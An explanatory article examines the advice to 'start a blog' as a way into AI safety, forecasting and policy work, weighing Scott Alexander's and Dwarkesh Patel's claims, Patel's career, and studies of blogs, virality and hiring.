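# "Start a blog": writing online as a way into AI safety, forecasting and policy

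## What did Scott Alexander and Dwarkesh Patel advise?

A blog is a site or newsletter where one person publishes essays under their own control. Today it is often on Substack, a platform that emails posts to readers and lets writers charge for subscriptions. Blogs are unusually influential among people who work on the risks of advanced AI, because much of the early argument about those risks took place on them. Some people in the field now recommend starting one as a career step. A blog gives its writer practice and contacts, and it can give employers, funders and readers evidence of the writer's ability or motivation. A much-discussed version of this recommendation comes from an April 2025 podcast.

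The host was Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and historians at length and began his own blog in college. One guest was Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. The other was Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and risked millions of dollars in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Alexander and Kokotajlo had come to discuss AI 2027, a scenario they and their co-authors released that day. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might start to automate AI research in 2027 and soon afterwards surpass human ability altogether. After two and a half hours, Patel changed the subject to blogging.

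### The exchange

When asked in the closing segment of Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Alexander said that about once a year he discovers a new blogger who really excites him. He admitted that this was a crazy number given the thousands of people on Substack, and that it partly reflected his own taste. But he thought the wider circle of readers who care about AI and economics also found roughly one great new blogger a year. He called good blogging "undersupplied" and said it follows a strong power law.

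A power law is a distribution in which a few people receive most of the readers, money or influence. The usual formula is p(x) ∼ 1/x^α, where x is the size of someone's earnings or audience and p(x) is how common that size is. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) applies it to creators' earnings on the membership site Patreon. If α is 2, earnings or audiences ten times as large are a hundredth as common. The tail of a bell curve falls much faster than this, so a power law produces a few enormous values. One cause is that recommendation systems direct attention to people who already have it.

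The one-a-year remark may not show that good writers are rare, because a power law in attention could leave only one new name a year in general conversation even if they were plentiful. Alexander said he doubted that there were many hidden gems, but he would not have come across writers who were still hidden.

He still recommended blogs, mainly because they build a writer's reputation. People take their questions about quantum computing to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who blogs, while probably hundreds of other professors in the area remain unknown because they don't. Aaronson illustrates the point well but is weak evidence for it. Nobody in the conversation tried to estimate what would have happened to him without the blog.

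Alexander's one instruction for getting good was to write every day, as he had done for the first year or two of Slate Star Codex. He said that newcomers who post daily very rarely get nowhere, and he called daily posting his best leading indicator. This may well be right as a forecast, but it is weaker as advice, because people who can keep up a daily schedule probably had energy and ideas to begin with, and he never noticed those who gave up after three weeks. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a path only by the people who succeeded on it. Patel, whose posts both guests praised during the conversation, does not write daily and said he couldn't. He spends a week or two on each post feeling that it is all worthless.

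Patel also asked about people who feel they have nothing to say. Alexander thought 90% of them were wrong, because their tweets and comments were full of ideas that they failed to remember and expand when they sat down to write. He suggested reading a lot and replying to whatever seemed mistaken. Patel added that his own early posts had been shallow and often wrong, and that beginners should expect the same.

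Patel called blogging a viable career and compared it to founding a startup. Parents may give a child's startup a 1% chance of success and still think it worth trying for what it teaches. Patel wanted people to see blogging the same way, since it builds a network and develops ideas even when it fails. He also thought it could pay very well. Alexander replied that making a lot of money "might be a crazy outcome". He guessed that bloggers are much less likely than startup founders to earn enough to quit their day jobs. He would aim to be like Aaronson, who kept his professorship and became the professor whose views everybody knows.

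Neither man had figures, but Alexander's doubts ran counter to his own success. In Astral Codex Ten's *boring inside baseball post* (2021), he said he had refused to believe Substack's estimate of what he could earn there, and then slightly exceeded it. He added that he had arrived with tens of thousands of readers gathered over ten years, and that most people would not make lots of money. By 2026 he earned more from subscriptions than from medicine, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *How To Blog* (2026), so disappointment does not explain his doubts. The startup comparison also overlooks a point in favour of his more modest goal: unlike most startups, a blog can run alongside a job.

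### Why so few?

Pressed to explain the shortage, Alexander called it a multiplication problem. Suppose great blogging takes five skills and 20% of people have each one. If the skills are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have another, then 0.2^5 of people, or 1 in 3,125, have all five. Alexander never gave a full list of the skills, but he mentioned having ideas, writing well, being prolific, and remembering an idea long enough to expand it.

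The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Only the first row of the table below uses Alexander's numbers; the other rows use invented numbers to show how much the result changes.

| Assumption | Calculation | People with all five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent skills, 20% have each | 0.2^5 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 20% have the first; anyone with the skills so far has a 50% chance of the next | 0.2 × 0.5^4 | 1 in 80 |
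| The same 20% of people have all five | 0.2 | 1 in 5 |
| Independent skills, but practice lifts each from 20% to 40% | 0.4^5 | about 1 in 98 |

If twice as many people had each skill, 32 times as many would have all of them. So if people can learn even part of what blogging takes, the 1 in 3,125 figure describes them before practice and is a poor guide to the chances of someone prepared to work at it. Alexander's advice to write daily assumes that people can learn these skills.

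If the five skills were unrelated, there should be four people who lack only productivity for every complete blogger (0.2^4 × 0.8, divided by 0.2^5). Alexander himself said that he had looked for such people and could name very few. The one he described, a writer known as Lou Keep, published about ten posts that readers still bring up years later. The skills may tend to come together, or people who write three good posts and stop may be hard to notice. Either way, the observation counts against the simplest version of his calculation.

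He saw other problems with it too. Many people write good books, journal articles or magazine pieces, so the ability to sustain a long argument can't be very rare. There are also many good posters on Twitter, Tumblr and LiveJournal (an older diary site), yet he estimated that only about 1% of them ever move to long essays. He wondered whether people have something like the "time horizon" that researchers measure in AI systems, the length of task they can complete, with many people able to write three superb paragraphs but no more. He dropped the idea when he remembered people who write books.

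Alexander's other explanation was that blogging takes courage. Some readers send him emails so well written that they could have been posts, but when he suggests starting a blog, they tell him they could never do that. He said almost every blogger he talks to is "within 1%" of lacking the nerve. He had nearly deleted some of his own pieces that readers went on to love. Patel thought "courage" was too flattering a word and compared the feeling to that of an aspiring actor at an audition, who is embarrassed but badly wants the part.

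A lack of courage would explain why capable people stay in comment sections. It also suggests a simple remedy, since an editor's approval might be enough, and Alexander spoke warmly of a planned fellowship for AI bloggers built on that idea. But he also noted that many of those shy posters have since opened Substacks, and most of these have not succeeded. Money had not helped much either. He recalled that an earlier blogging prize of around $100,000 produced about three extra bloggers. He told Patel more than once that he did not understand the shortage. He seems to have been offering two partial guesses about a pattern he had noticed, not estimating a beginner's chances at 1 in 3,125.

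### Does an audience build slowly?

The sharpest disagreement was over Patel's suspicion that the slow, compounding growth of a fan base is "fake". His example was *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on AI. Patel said that Aschenbrenner had not spent years collecting followers, but that the essays were very good and everybody who mattered read them. He expected the same to happen with AI 2027, and thought it also held for work an order of magnitude smaller.

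Alexander answered that, judging by his traffic statistics, Slate Star Codex had grown extremely gradually. About 1% of the people who read one of his viral posts stayed, so it took dozens of such posts to build a readership. Smoothed out, traffic rose steadily for about three years and then levelled off when, he imagined, as many readers were leaving as arriving.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a blogger has one hit a month, each hit reaches 20,000 new people, and 1% of them become regular readers. That adds 200 regulars a month. Suppose also that 5% of existing regulars leave each month. If R is the number of regulars this month, next month's number is 0.95 × R + 200. The blog has about 1,840 regulars after one year, 2,830 after two and 3,370 after three. It can never pass 4,000, because at that size the 5% who leave each month equal the 200 who arrive. Without departures,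 it would have reached 7,200 in three years and kept growing.

Suppose a second writer has Patel's kind of success, with one essay that a million people read, and then publishes nothing else. If the same 1% of readers become regulars, the essay brings in 10,000 overnight, more than the first blogger will ever have. But with 5% leaving each month, about 5,400 remain after a year, and the steady blogger overtakes the second writer early in the third year. On these assumptions, a writer can gain a real fan base in a day but has to keep publishing to maintain it.

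Alexander's paid subscriptions have followed a somewhat similar course, even though his blog is one of the best known in its field. *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025) says that many people subscribed when Astral Codex Ten launched in 2021, as the New York Times was covering the blog, and that the total grew gradually for a year while hardly anyone left. Then the first subscribers began to cancel or let their cards expire, and the total fell every year from 2022, though by 2025 it seemed to be levelling out. These figures cover only paying subscribers, not all readers.

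Some independent evidence comes from news outlets rather than blogs. *Evaluating the effect of viral news on social media engagement* (Sangiorgio, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) studied over a thousand European outlets on Facebook and YouTube. It counted a post as viral if it spread far more widely and drew far more reactions than was normal for the outlet. It then compared engagement over the next two to six weeks with the level expected from the weeks before. Most viral posts brought no significant increase, and they rarely led to sustained growth. Effects that built up slowly lasted longer than sudden ones. This tends to support Alexander's view, although six weeks is short and likes are a poor measure of reader loyalty.

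A companion study lends Patel some support. In *Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media*, Sangiorgio, Cinelli and colleagues (2024) found that over days and weeks an outlet's growth in engagement did not depend on how many followers it had. If that carries over to essays, an unknown writer's piece can spread widely without an existing audience. However, the smallest outlets in the comparison already had at least 10,000 followers, far more than most new bloggers have.

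Patel and Alexander disagreed partly because they were counting different things. Patel cared whether the people who matter read a given piece, while Alexander counted readers who come back. A piece can reach important people without gaining any regular readers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Writing #3* (2026) that his article in the New York Times had no visible effect on his subscriber graph, though he thought it could still have reached important people he could not reach otherwise. Alexander also pointed out that the team behind AI 2027 was running a deliberate publicity campaign that included Patel's podcast, which Patel's theory has trouble accounting for. Alexander said a writer can get on that podcast and into the New York Times, or can gain readers "organically", which takes very long.

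### Alexander's own route

"Organically" needs qualifying in Alexander's case. In his *Statement on New York Times Article*, he says he started a blog in college, under his first and middle names, and kept writing through medical school and residency. On the podcast he put his time on LiveJournal at about five years, after first saying eight to ten. People there liked his posts, but to everyone else it was just another LiveJournal. He then spent a year or two on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, where he wrote as "Yvain", according to the EA Forum's *Scott Alexander*. He credits its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with much of his worldview, and says LessWrong convinced him he could move up to something bigger. He started Slate Star Codex in early 2013. He asked Patel what other career needs seven years of positive feedback before you apply for your first position.

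On his own site, Alexander suddenly got orders of magnitude more attention, because people now saw him as having a "real blog" they could discuss. He told this as a story about courage and packaging, but he was also a much more experienced writer with many ideas saved up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why Do I Suck?* he recalls that he began Slate Star Codex at 28 with well-developed thoughts on many subjects and spent about five hundred essays writing most of them down. He was also part of the rationalist community around LessWrong when its members were finding interesting ideas in journals and old books, and he was the best-known blogger listening. Few beginners today will find a similar supply of ideas that other bloggers haven't already used.

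Alexander also had help. Slate Star Codex's *We've Got Five Years, What A Surprise* thanks established bloggers, including Aaronson, and journalists such as Ross Douthat and Conor Friedersdorf, who linked to him and encouraged him when he was fairly new. His readership grew slowly, as he said, but he did not rely on strangers finding him by chance.

### The 2026 clarification

A year after the podcast, Alexander was advising at Inkhaven, a residency where aspiring bloggers must publish a post every day. A mentee brought up the one-a-year remark. The first Inkhaven class alone had 40 people, so the odds looked very poor. In *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, an April 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he called the remark "perhaps ill-advised" and distinguished two ways of attracting readers.

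One way is to write brilliantly about anything. He has no interest in finance, yet after a single issue of Matt Levine's finance newsletter he knew he would read it nearly every day for the rest of his life. People would read a writer that good on even the dullest subject. The other way is to write competently about something readers already care about. An AI expert who explains some detail of how to train a model will find an audience among people who want to train models, as long as the prose isn't bad enough to drive them away. He wrote that new writers of the first kind appear once a year, "maybe less", but that dozens of bloggers meet the lower standard of the second. Mowshowitz agreed that most success will come the second way.

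So the original estimate stands, and if anything Alexander lowered it, but he withdrew the suggestion that beginners should measure themselves against it. This fits what he said about Aaronson in 2025, when he already preferred being known within a field to being a star. It also partly solves the multiplication problem. If competent prose and knowledge of a subject are the only requirements, and 20% of people have each, the chance is 1 in 25. That figure is as invented as the others, but it shows how much the odds depend on the kind of blogger one has in mind.

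Alexander did not say whether "dozens" meant dozens of new writers each year or dozens altogether, and for a class of 40 the difference is large. He also did not say how many people try. The lower bar moves the difficulty from the prose to the subject, since the AI expert in his example has to be an expert first. His other example is more encouraging on this point. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog is, in Alexander's judgement, competent but not brilliant, and picks topics that everyone else has already argued over. Alexander still thinks he "rules Substack", because he takes those topics seriously enough that many of his posts could serve as the standard reference.

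## How did Dwarkesh Patel rise, and what does his case show?

Patel is the usual example of what publishing online can do for someone with no reputation. In about four years he went from a college dorm room to a business built on interviews, including some with the heads of AI companies. Blogging helped, but less than his enthusiasm for it might suggest.

### From a dorm room to a business

Patel started his podcast in 2020, aged 19, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. According to the New York Times profile quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026), he was bored with online classes and emailed Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, about how three of Caplan's books had changed his thinking. Caplan became his first guest. Patel told Mercury, a financial technology company that profiled him, that Caplan had assumed the podcast already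 existed, when it didn't even have a name. He called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century club of scientists and inventors. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The mission*, a strategy note from late 2025, he recalls that he later changed the name because people kept taking it for a cryptocurrency show.

Caplan happened to spend a couple of months in Austin that summer. He had lunch with Patel nearly every day and helped him get other guests, including Caplan's colleague Tyler Cowen, but the audience stayed tiny. In a progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, written around August 2024, Patel says that he hadn't applied for jobs by the time he graduated. Anil Varanasi, co-founder of the network-equipment company Meter and a former student of Caplan's, then asked what it would cost for him to podcast and blog full time for six months. Patel said $10,000, which he thought was high because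 he was living with his parents.

Accounts differ on when Varanasi made his offer. According to the Times profile, Patel had one episode and a couple of blog posts at the time. Patel remembers having a few hundred listeners, and says a project called Effective Ideas gave him a second small grant a month later. *We're announcing a $100,000 blog prize* (Whitaker, 2022) advertised that project's awards, along with grants for promising young writers, on 7 March 2022. So Varanasi's money probably arrived early that year, well over a year after the first episode.

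In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode from early 2025, Patel credited Varanasi and a foundation that Leopold Aschenbrenner used to run with keeping him going when it "just did not make sense". He probably meant the Effective Ideas grant, because the FTX Future Fund, where Aschenbrenner worked, helped pay for that project. Effective Ideas also appears to be the prize that Alexander remembered as producing only about three extra bloggers. Cowen's grant programme, Emergent Ventures, also supported Patel in April 2022.

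On 14 April 2022 Patel published "The mystery of the miracle year", an essay about great scientists who made several discoveries in a single year. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, shared it. Patel considers it his first big success but doesn't think it contained any great insight. He had published several similar pieces, and one happened to catch "the right guy's attention".

His patrons gave him the grants before this success, so they weren't following other people's judgment. In Dwarkesh Podcast's progress update, he says the essay made him put off quitting for a couple of months, but that for at least another year he still planned to wind the podcast down and found a startup. He moved to San Francisco and began building demos on top of OpenAI's GPT models. Infinite Loops (2023), another podcast, had him as a guest that February and cited praise from Bezos, Cowen and the investor Paul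 Graham in its introduction, but he was still thinking of giving up. He says that for two years he was two months away from quitting.

He changed his mind in 2024, while selling advertising for an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. His business account was overdrawn by 23 cents after the interview. He realized from the prices advertisers would pay that he could afford a full-time editor, perhaps several. Caplan writes in *My Dwarkesh Story* that the podcast had millions of subscribers by the time of the 2026 Times profile.

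### How one contact led to the next

Patel thinks the people he met helped him improve more than anything else. A good episode gives experts a reason to spend time with him. Some become friends and teach him about their field, which makes the next episode slightly better and helps him meet people in other fields. He doubts that anyone improves much through repetition alone, because people who get no feedback keep doing what they did before. Alexander's advice to write every day has a different emphasis.

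His example is a post about a trip to China. While writing it, Patel worried that it was just some random and slightly embarrassing travel stories, but it brought him what he calls "an amazing China network". He expected any later episode on China to be better for it. This suggests that a single post can connect a writer with experts in a new field. But hundreds of thousands of people already followed his work by then, so a beginner with the same stories would probably have heard from fewer experts.

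Meeting experts can't be the whole explanation. In the 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel remarks that many podcasters have interviewed experts for years without seeming much smarter for it. He spends up to two weeks preparing for each guest, and he had recently persuaded three friends to tutor him in economics, computer hardware and physics. He also found that his AI interviews became far better after he wrote an essay on scaling, the question of whether AI models will keep improving as developers make them larger and train them on more data. He is judging his own work, but his experience is a good argument for writing even when few people read the result, because he had to form a view before he could ask an expert what was wrong with it.

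Location also mattered. Patel says he probably wouldn't cover AI as much as he does if he hadn't moved to San Francisco. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, who interviewed him in the question-and-answer episode, were Anthropic researchers and friends he went to the gym with. He told them that the podcast's output came from them and a couple of others feeding him ideas. His general manager also came through this circle. He spent a year looking and received close to 1,000 applications, then hired Max Farrens, a childhood friend of Bricken's.

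### Short video

Patel thinks people who want to do similar work consistently put too little effort into distribution, which means getting finished material in front of an audience. He had the most success with YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of very short videos, which he estimates produced at least half of the podcast's growth. He says he would never have predicted this. He had no comparable success on TikTok.

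The clips also took skilled labour. Patel found a couple of his editors by running a competition to make clips from the show. By early 2025 he had three or four, including a former farmer in Argentina and someone who had worked on one of MrBeast's YouTube channels.

"At least half" is a rough guess about podcast listeners, and it doesn't cover how people found his essays. But the two audiences overlap, because he also releases narrations of his essays on the podcast and YouTube. When Patel mentioned in April 2025 that his posts kept doing better than he expected, Alexander pointed out that he already had fans who would read them. A new writer who publishes similar essays without the podcast or the clips is trying something Patel hasn't done.

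### The essayist and his critics

Patel wrote little for most of his rise. The essay list on the Dwarkesh Podcast site has a handful of entries between April 2022 and August 2024, and in 2025 he still said he wasn't a regular writer. Late that year, in Dwarkesh Podcast's strategy note, he announced a move "from the age of podcasts to the age of essays". He explained that guests often can't answer complicated questions on the spot.

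He wrote one of them in an afternoon, about why the AI scripts he had made for his business helped so little. He blamed the models' lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience on the job. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later named the same bottleneck. Patel admits he can't know whether either had read him, so the episode is better evidence of his judgement than of his influence.

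Patel wrote more in 2026 and began to pay for help with research. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he offered $20,000 for short essays and said he was using the prize to find a research collaborator. He wanted to help answer the big questions instead of only asking them. The prize drew over 600 entries, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's announcement of the winners.

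Patel published his most ambitious essay so far on 13 November 2026, six years after he had written to an economist as a bored student. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argued that AI systems will soon be as good as the best humans at AI research, and that the resulting burst of progress will produce superintelligence by 2030. This process, in which AI makes better AI, is called recursive self-improvement. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026) covered his change of mind in *Quickly, There's No Time*, alongside new forecasts from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the AI Futures Project.

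Patel also drew on his contacts for the essay. He thanks Thomas Larsen, one of the AI 2027 team, for working through much of it with him. One of its arguments, about how researchers could have invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models) two years sooner, comes from an unfinished blog post by Douglas.

A reader called Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Jim had such a job, and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. The same concern applies to most people who comment for a living, because they learn about work by talking to people and may miss difficulties that are obvious to anyone doing it.

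In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said that he does use AI every day and that whether he has a real job is "debatable". He added that he had spent a year and a half making much the same argument as Jim, that models which can't learn on the job are less useful than they look. He said GPT-6 could solve a famous mathematical problem but couldn't be his video editor. He expects the breakthrough to come in AI research, where success is unusually easy to measure, and thinks it would then spread to other work.

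This is a fair answer to Jim, since slow progress in an ordinary office is weak evidence about a field with much clearer measures of success. It answers the general worry less well, because Patel isn't an AI researcher either. He has said that learning enough to ask good questions is much easier than learning to practise in a field. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure is most of the difficulty in AI research, the sort of point a practitioner would notice.

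Patel partly makes up for this with money and help. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, ran a study to find out whether data or model design explained more of the recent progress in the first stage of training, and found that data did. The study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps as much as $100,000. He has also argued, in Dwarkesh Podcast's strategy note, that the AI companies keep few important secrets and that outsiders may think better about the big picture because they have the time. He may be right about the big picture, but his November essay relies heavily on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic and on an assessment by METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. A beginner can read the same reports but will struggle to pay for the experiments or get Douglas on the phone.

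Patel writes essays, but interviewing is still a large part of his work. Three days after replying to his critics, he released *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had won second place in Patel's blog prize.

### The lottery winner's advice

When young people ask Patel what to do with their lives, he tells them to start a blog and become "the Matt Levine of AI", after the finance writer Alexander admires. He considers the niche completely empty, though he acknowledges that some people are trying to fill it. A friend jokes that he is like a country bumpkin who won the lottery and now urges everyone he meets to buy a scratch card.

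The joke describes survivorship bias accurately. Patel knows how his own podcast turned out, but nobody interviews the students who started similar ones in 2020 and stopped. He acknowledges his luck, and wrote in late 2025 that someone who wins the lottery twice is less lucky than he is. Still, unlike with a scratch card, skill and effort affect how a blog turns out.

Patel defends the advice by arguing that people risk little by blogging on the side for three months, and that most never try seriously for long enough to find out whether they are any good. He adds that some people are terrible and shouldn't persist. The risk may well be small, but three months is a poor test. Patel had a few hundred listeners well over a year after he started, and took about four years to see a business in it. If he had judged himself by his audience after three months, he would have concluded that he should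 stop. He thinks he was slowly improving in those years. That makes his patrons more important, because they paid for some of the time when he had little to show.

It is hard to say how much any one of them mattered. Caplan thinks Patel would probably have done just as well without him, though "conceivably I really was the marginal factor". Varanasi once told Patel, half joking, that the grant was one of his biggest regrets because it kept a talented person on a tiny podcast. According to the profile in Marginal Revolution, Varanasi has made similar offers to other promising young people. Their outcomes would be better evidence than Patel's success, because Varanasi chose them before anyone knew how they would do.

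Patel's case shows that an unknown student can get a busy expert's attention by reading the expert's work closely, and that a small body of public work can attract a patron before an audience. It shows much less about blogging by itself. When a listener asked how a new writer could make it on Substack, Patel suggested book reviews, because a reviewer has something to react to and doesn't need a worldview of their own. He also suggested starting a podcast.

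## Does public writing lead to jobs and influence in AI?

Patel mostly interviewed people during his rise, so writers who relied mainly on essays are a better test of the advice. Daniel Kokotajlo, Gwern Branwen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dean Ball are four such writers who are well known in AI. A post may help its writer get a job, and it may change what experts believe or what a government does. Any of these results can happen without the others, though people who recommend blogging often conflate them. Branwen, for example, influenced AI researchers while living on about $12,000 a year.

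### Getting hired

Kokotajlo looks like the clearest case of a post leading to a job. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* says he got most of it right. The US restricted chip exports to China and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy sooner than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted didn't happen. But Alexander thought the forecast, written before ChatGPT existed, could almost pass for a history of the period. Alexander added that he "wasn't the only one who noticed", and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later.

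That wording implies that the post got Kokotajlo the job, but Alexander gives no evidence for this. Neither Kokotajlo nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly why the company hired him. The forecast's accuracy can't have been the main reason, because in 2022 most of the years it covered were still to come. OpenAI may have liked the post's reasoning or Kokotajlo's earlier career. According to his forum profile, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, he had already left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research groups concerned with advanced AI.

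The post's effect on Kokotajlo's next project is easier to trace, since it helped him find a famous collaborator. Alexander told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the 2021 forecast was why he was so excited about the planned sequel, which became AI 2027. Kokotajlo thought Alexander was hyping the forecast a little too much. By the time of the interview, Alexander had spent months as a part-time volunteer on the sequel's writing and publicity.

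Researchers at AI companies don't make strong claims for blogs as a way into the field. In the question-and-answer episode, Patel started to ask whether the blogs that Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken used to write had helped them get their jobs at Anthropic. Douglas first said "Not that," then said they were "somewhat relevant". He was more definite when Patel asked whether newcomers could still get noticed by solving an open problem in a public software project. He said that was "still what we look for in hiring".

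Employers can look at a blog or a software fix for evidence of ability or motivation. The fix is better evidence for an engineering job because it is a sample of the work itself. By the same reasoning, essays should count for more in forecasting and policy than in engineering, because much of the work in those fields is written analysis.

Research fellowships are a more common route into technical safety work. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Applicants to its current technical programme submit a résumé and at least two references, then take a coding test and work tests and have an interview. Writing samples are optional. Constellation encourages applicants to include a reference from its network, and a good post might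 help an applicant get to know someone in that network.

Comparing that 80% with a blogger's chances would be a mistake, because Astra chooses people who already look likely to get these jobs. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fellowship takes 50 people and 40 find work in AI safety. If 30 of them would have found it anyway, only ten got jobs because of the fellowship. Its placement rate is 80%, but it raised its fellows' chances by 20 percentage points.

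Bricken described how this selection can strengthen over time. Early fellows at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers, did good work and got good jobs. Better mentors also joined, and he thinks the quality of later fellows has kept rising. A programme's placement rate could therefore improve partly because stronger people apply.

Nobody knows how many people have started a blog in the hope of getting an AI safety job. A fair comparison with Astra's fellows would need a list of those people, matched with fellows of similar ability. Astra's fellows also get $8,400 a month, a senior mentor and help finding a job afterwards. A more useful study would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many found work in the field some other way.

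Economists have run a randomized experiment on a related question, whether public attention helps people get hired. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 519 people looking for jobs as economists in 2022–23. Each candidate wrote a tweet about their main research paper, and the researchers posted all the tweets from one account. They then asked 80 established economists to share the tweets of randomly chosen candidates, usually with a neutral comment. An algorithm, with some manual corrections, matched candidates to economists who worked on similar topics. The economists shared 88% of their assigned tweets.

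| Outcome | Average without promotion | Estimated effect of promotion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the tweet | 899 | +3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Likes | 3.9 | +11.8 | 8.4 to 15.2 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | +1.2 | −1.0 to 3.5 |
| Campus visits | 5.4 | +1.1 | 0.06 to 2.04 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.05 to 0.87 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Promotion clearly brought attention, and it probably led to about one more campus visit, the stage at which a department seriously considers a candidate. That gain is useful, roughly equal to the gain from having a paper published or under revision. But the estimate for visits is fragile because about a fifth of the candidates never reported how their search went. When Qiu and colleagues allowed for the possibility that promotion had affected who replied, the range of estimates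 included zero.

Promoted women got an average of 0.9 more offers than women who weren't promoted, while other candidates had no clear gain. Promotion made no clear difference to salaries. In both groups, 92% of those who replied had found a job by the end. The experiment suggests that attention can give a candidate more options, but it doesn't show that attention helped anyone find work who would otherwise have had none.

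The details are somewhat encouraging for an unknown blogger, because support from the right specialist seems to matter more than a large audience. Candidates did better when the economist who shared their work had many citations, but not when that economist had many followers. Those whose promoters had smaller followings got 3.6 more interviews than the rest.

Graduates of top-30 universities gained the most, which is less encouraging. In *Peter Rousseau comments on our field experiment involving the Econ job market* (2026), the secretary of the American Economic Association expects the opposite if every candidate received publicity. The strongest candidates can accept only one job each, so wider publicity might help employers find people they had overlooked. But every candidate in the experiment had a research paper to show and was applying when departments were hiring. The experiment also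 tested what happens when a respected person shares someone's work, and a beginner has to earn that support first.

### Changing what experts believe

Branwen, an independent writer who uses a pseudonym, had no such position. In 2020 he published "The Scaling Hypothesis", which argued that scaling would keep making AI more capable. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recalls coming across an early version of this idea in the mid-2000s and finding it ludicrous. He changed his mind gradually as he read many papers in which bigger models did more, and OpenAI's GPT-3 finally convinced him. When people on Twitter dismissed its results as unimpressive, he got so angry that he wrote up his argument.

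Bricken told Patel that Branwen has had "a big influence" on his thinking about AI. This is good evidence that a blogger can influence a researcher at a leading company, though Bricken didn't say what he would have believed or done without Branwen's writing. Branwen's essay can't have given OpenAI the idea of scaling, because OpenAI had already built GPT-3. It probably influenced people elsewhere, who may have taken the idea seriously sooner because of it.

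The money came four years later, through Patel's audience. Patel interviewed Branwen in 2024 and then persuaded him to set up a donation page. Branwen says he has since received a six-figure sum and many offers of short-term housing, and that this sped up his move to the San Francisco Bay Area. He thinks his pseudonym helped him get a hearing, because people have to read at least a little of his work before they can dismiss it. But he also had more than a decade of reading behind him when he wrote the essay, which few beginners can match.

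Aschenbrenner had a more conventional credential, having worked at OpenAI until shortly before he published *Situational Awareness* in 2024. Douglas remembers everyone at every event in the city talking about it for the following week. An essay can evidently become the main topic of conversation in a professional circle within days, but Douglas didn't say that it changed anyone's mind, and people also talk about essays they disagree with.

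Douglas also claimed more broadly that high-quality, in-depth writing about AI is "almost invariably" shared and read. Patel agreed. He had asked a famous blogger how long it takes everyone else to discover a writer the blogger has just found, and the blogger said about a week. Patel concluded that good writers get noticed very efficiently. But Douglas, like Alexander, can't count the good posts that never reached him. The blogger may also find new writers only after other people have started sharing them, which would produce the same short gap.

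Douglas thought a piece doesn't need a new insight to succeed, because readers value a clear statement of ideas they already half know. That helps beginners who worry about originality. It also means a post can spread widely among experts because they already agreed with it.

In *The Impact of Economics Blogs*, McKenzie and Özler (2011) tried to measure blogs' effects on attention, reputation and belief separately. They first took 107 research papers that eight popular blogs had linked to and compared each paper's readership in the month of the link with its usual level. A link from Marginal Revolution added about 295 views of a paper's summary and 39 downloads, while a typical paper in a leading economics series got about ten views and four downloads a month. Most of the effect disappeared quickly. One paper on tariffs went from less than one download a month to 151 when Paul Krugman linked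 to it, then soon fell back to less than one.

McKenzie and Özler then compared bloggers' reputations with those of economists who had similar publication records. In a survey of 299 American economists, bloggers were about 40 percentage points more likely to be among those whom colleagues most admired. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, since bloggers may also write books or appear on television. Most of the economists they compared were among the 500 highest ranked in the world, so the result is very little evidence of what a blog will do for a beginner's reputation.

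Their best evidence on whether blogs change readers' beliefs comes from an experiment with a World Bank blog they had just started with two colleagues. They took 619 economics students and development workers and emailed a random selection to encourage them to read it. Two months later, about 28% of that group had read the blog in the past month, compared with 18% of the others. The people who read it because of the emails thought more highly of the World Bank's research. But they did no better on questions about the content of the posts, and most of their views on research methods hadn't clearly changed.

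Readers reported much larger effects in an earlier survey. Among those who read economics blogs, 44% of development workers said that a post had changed their view of some policy in the past month, compared with 10% of assistant professors. Two months with one new blog may be too short a test, or people may overestimate how often a post changes their mind. The low figure for professors suggests that experts are harder to persuade than people who have to apply the research.

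### Changing what governments do

Even bloggers with very large audiences have had trouble naming a policy they changed. When McKenzie and Özler asked the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw, he replied that "nothing specific comes to mind". Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, couldn't think of a case where his blog had affected policy, though he could think of many where it should have.
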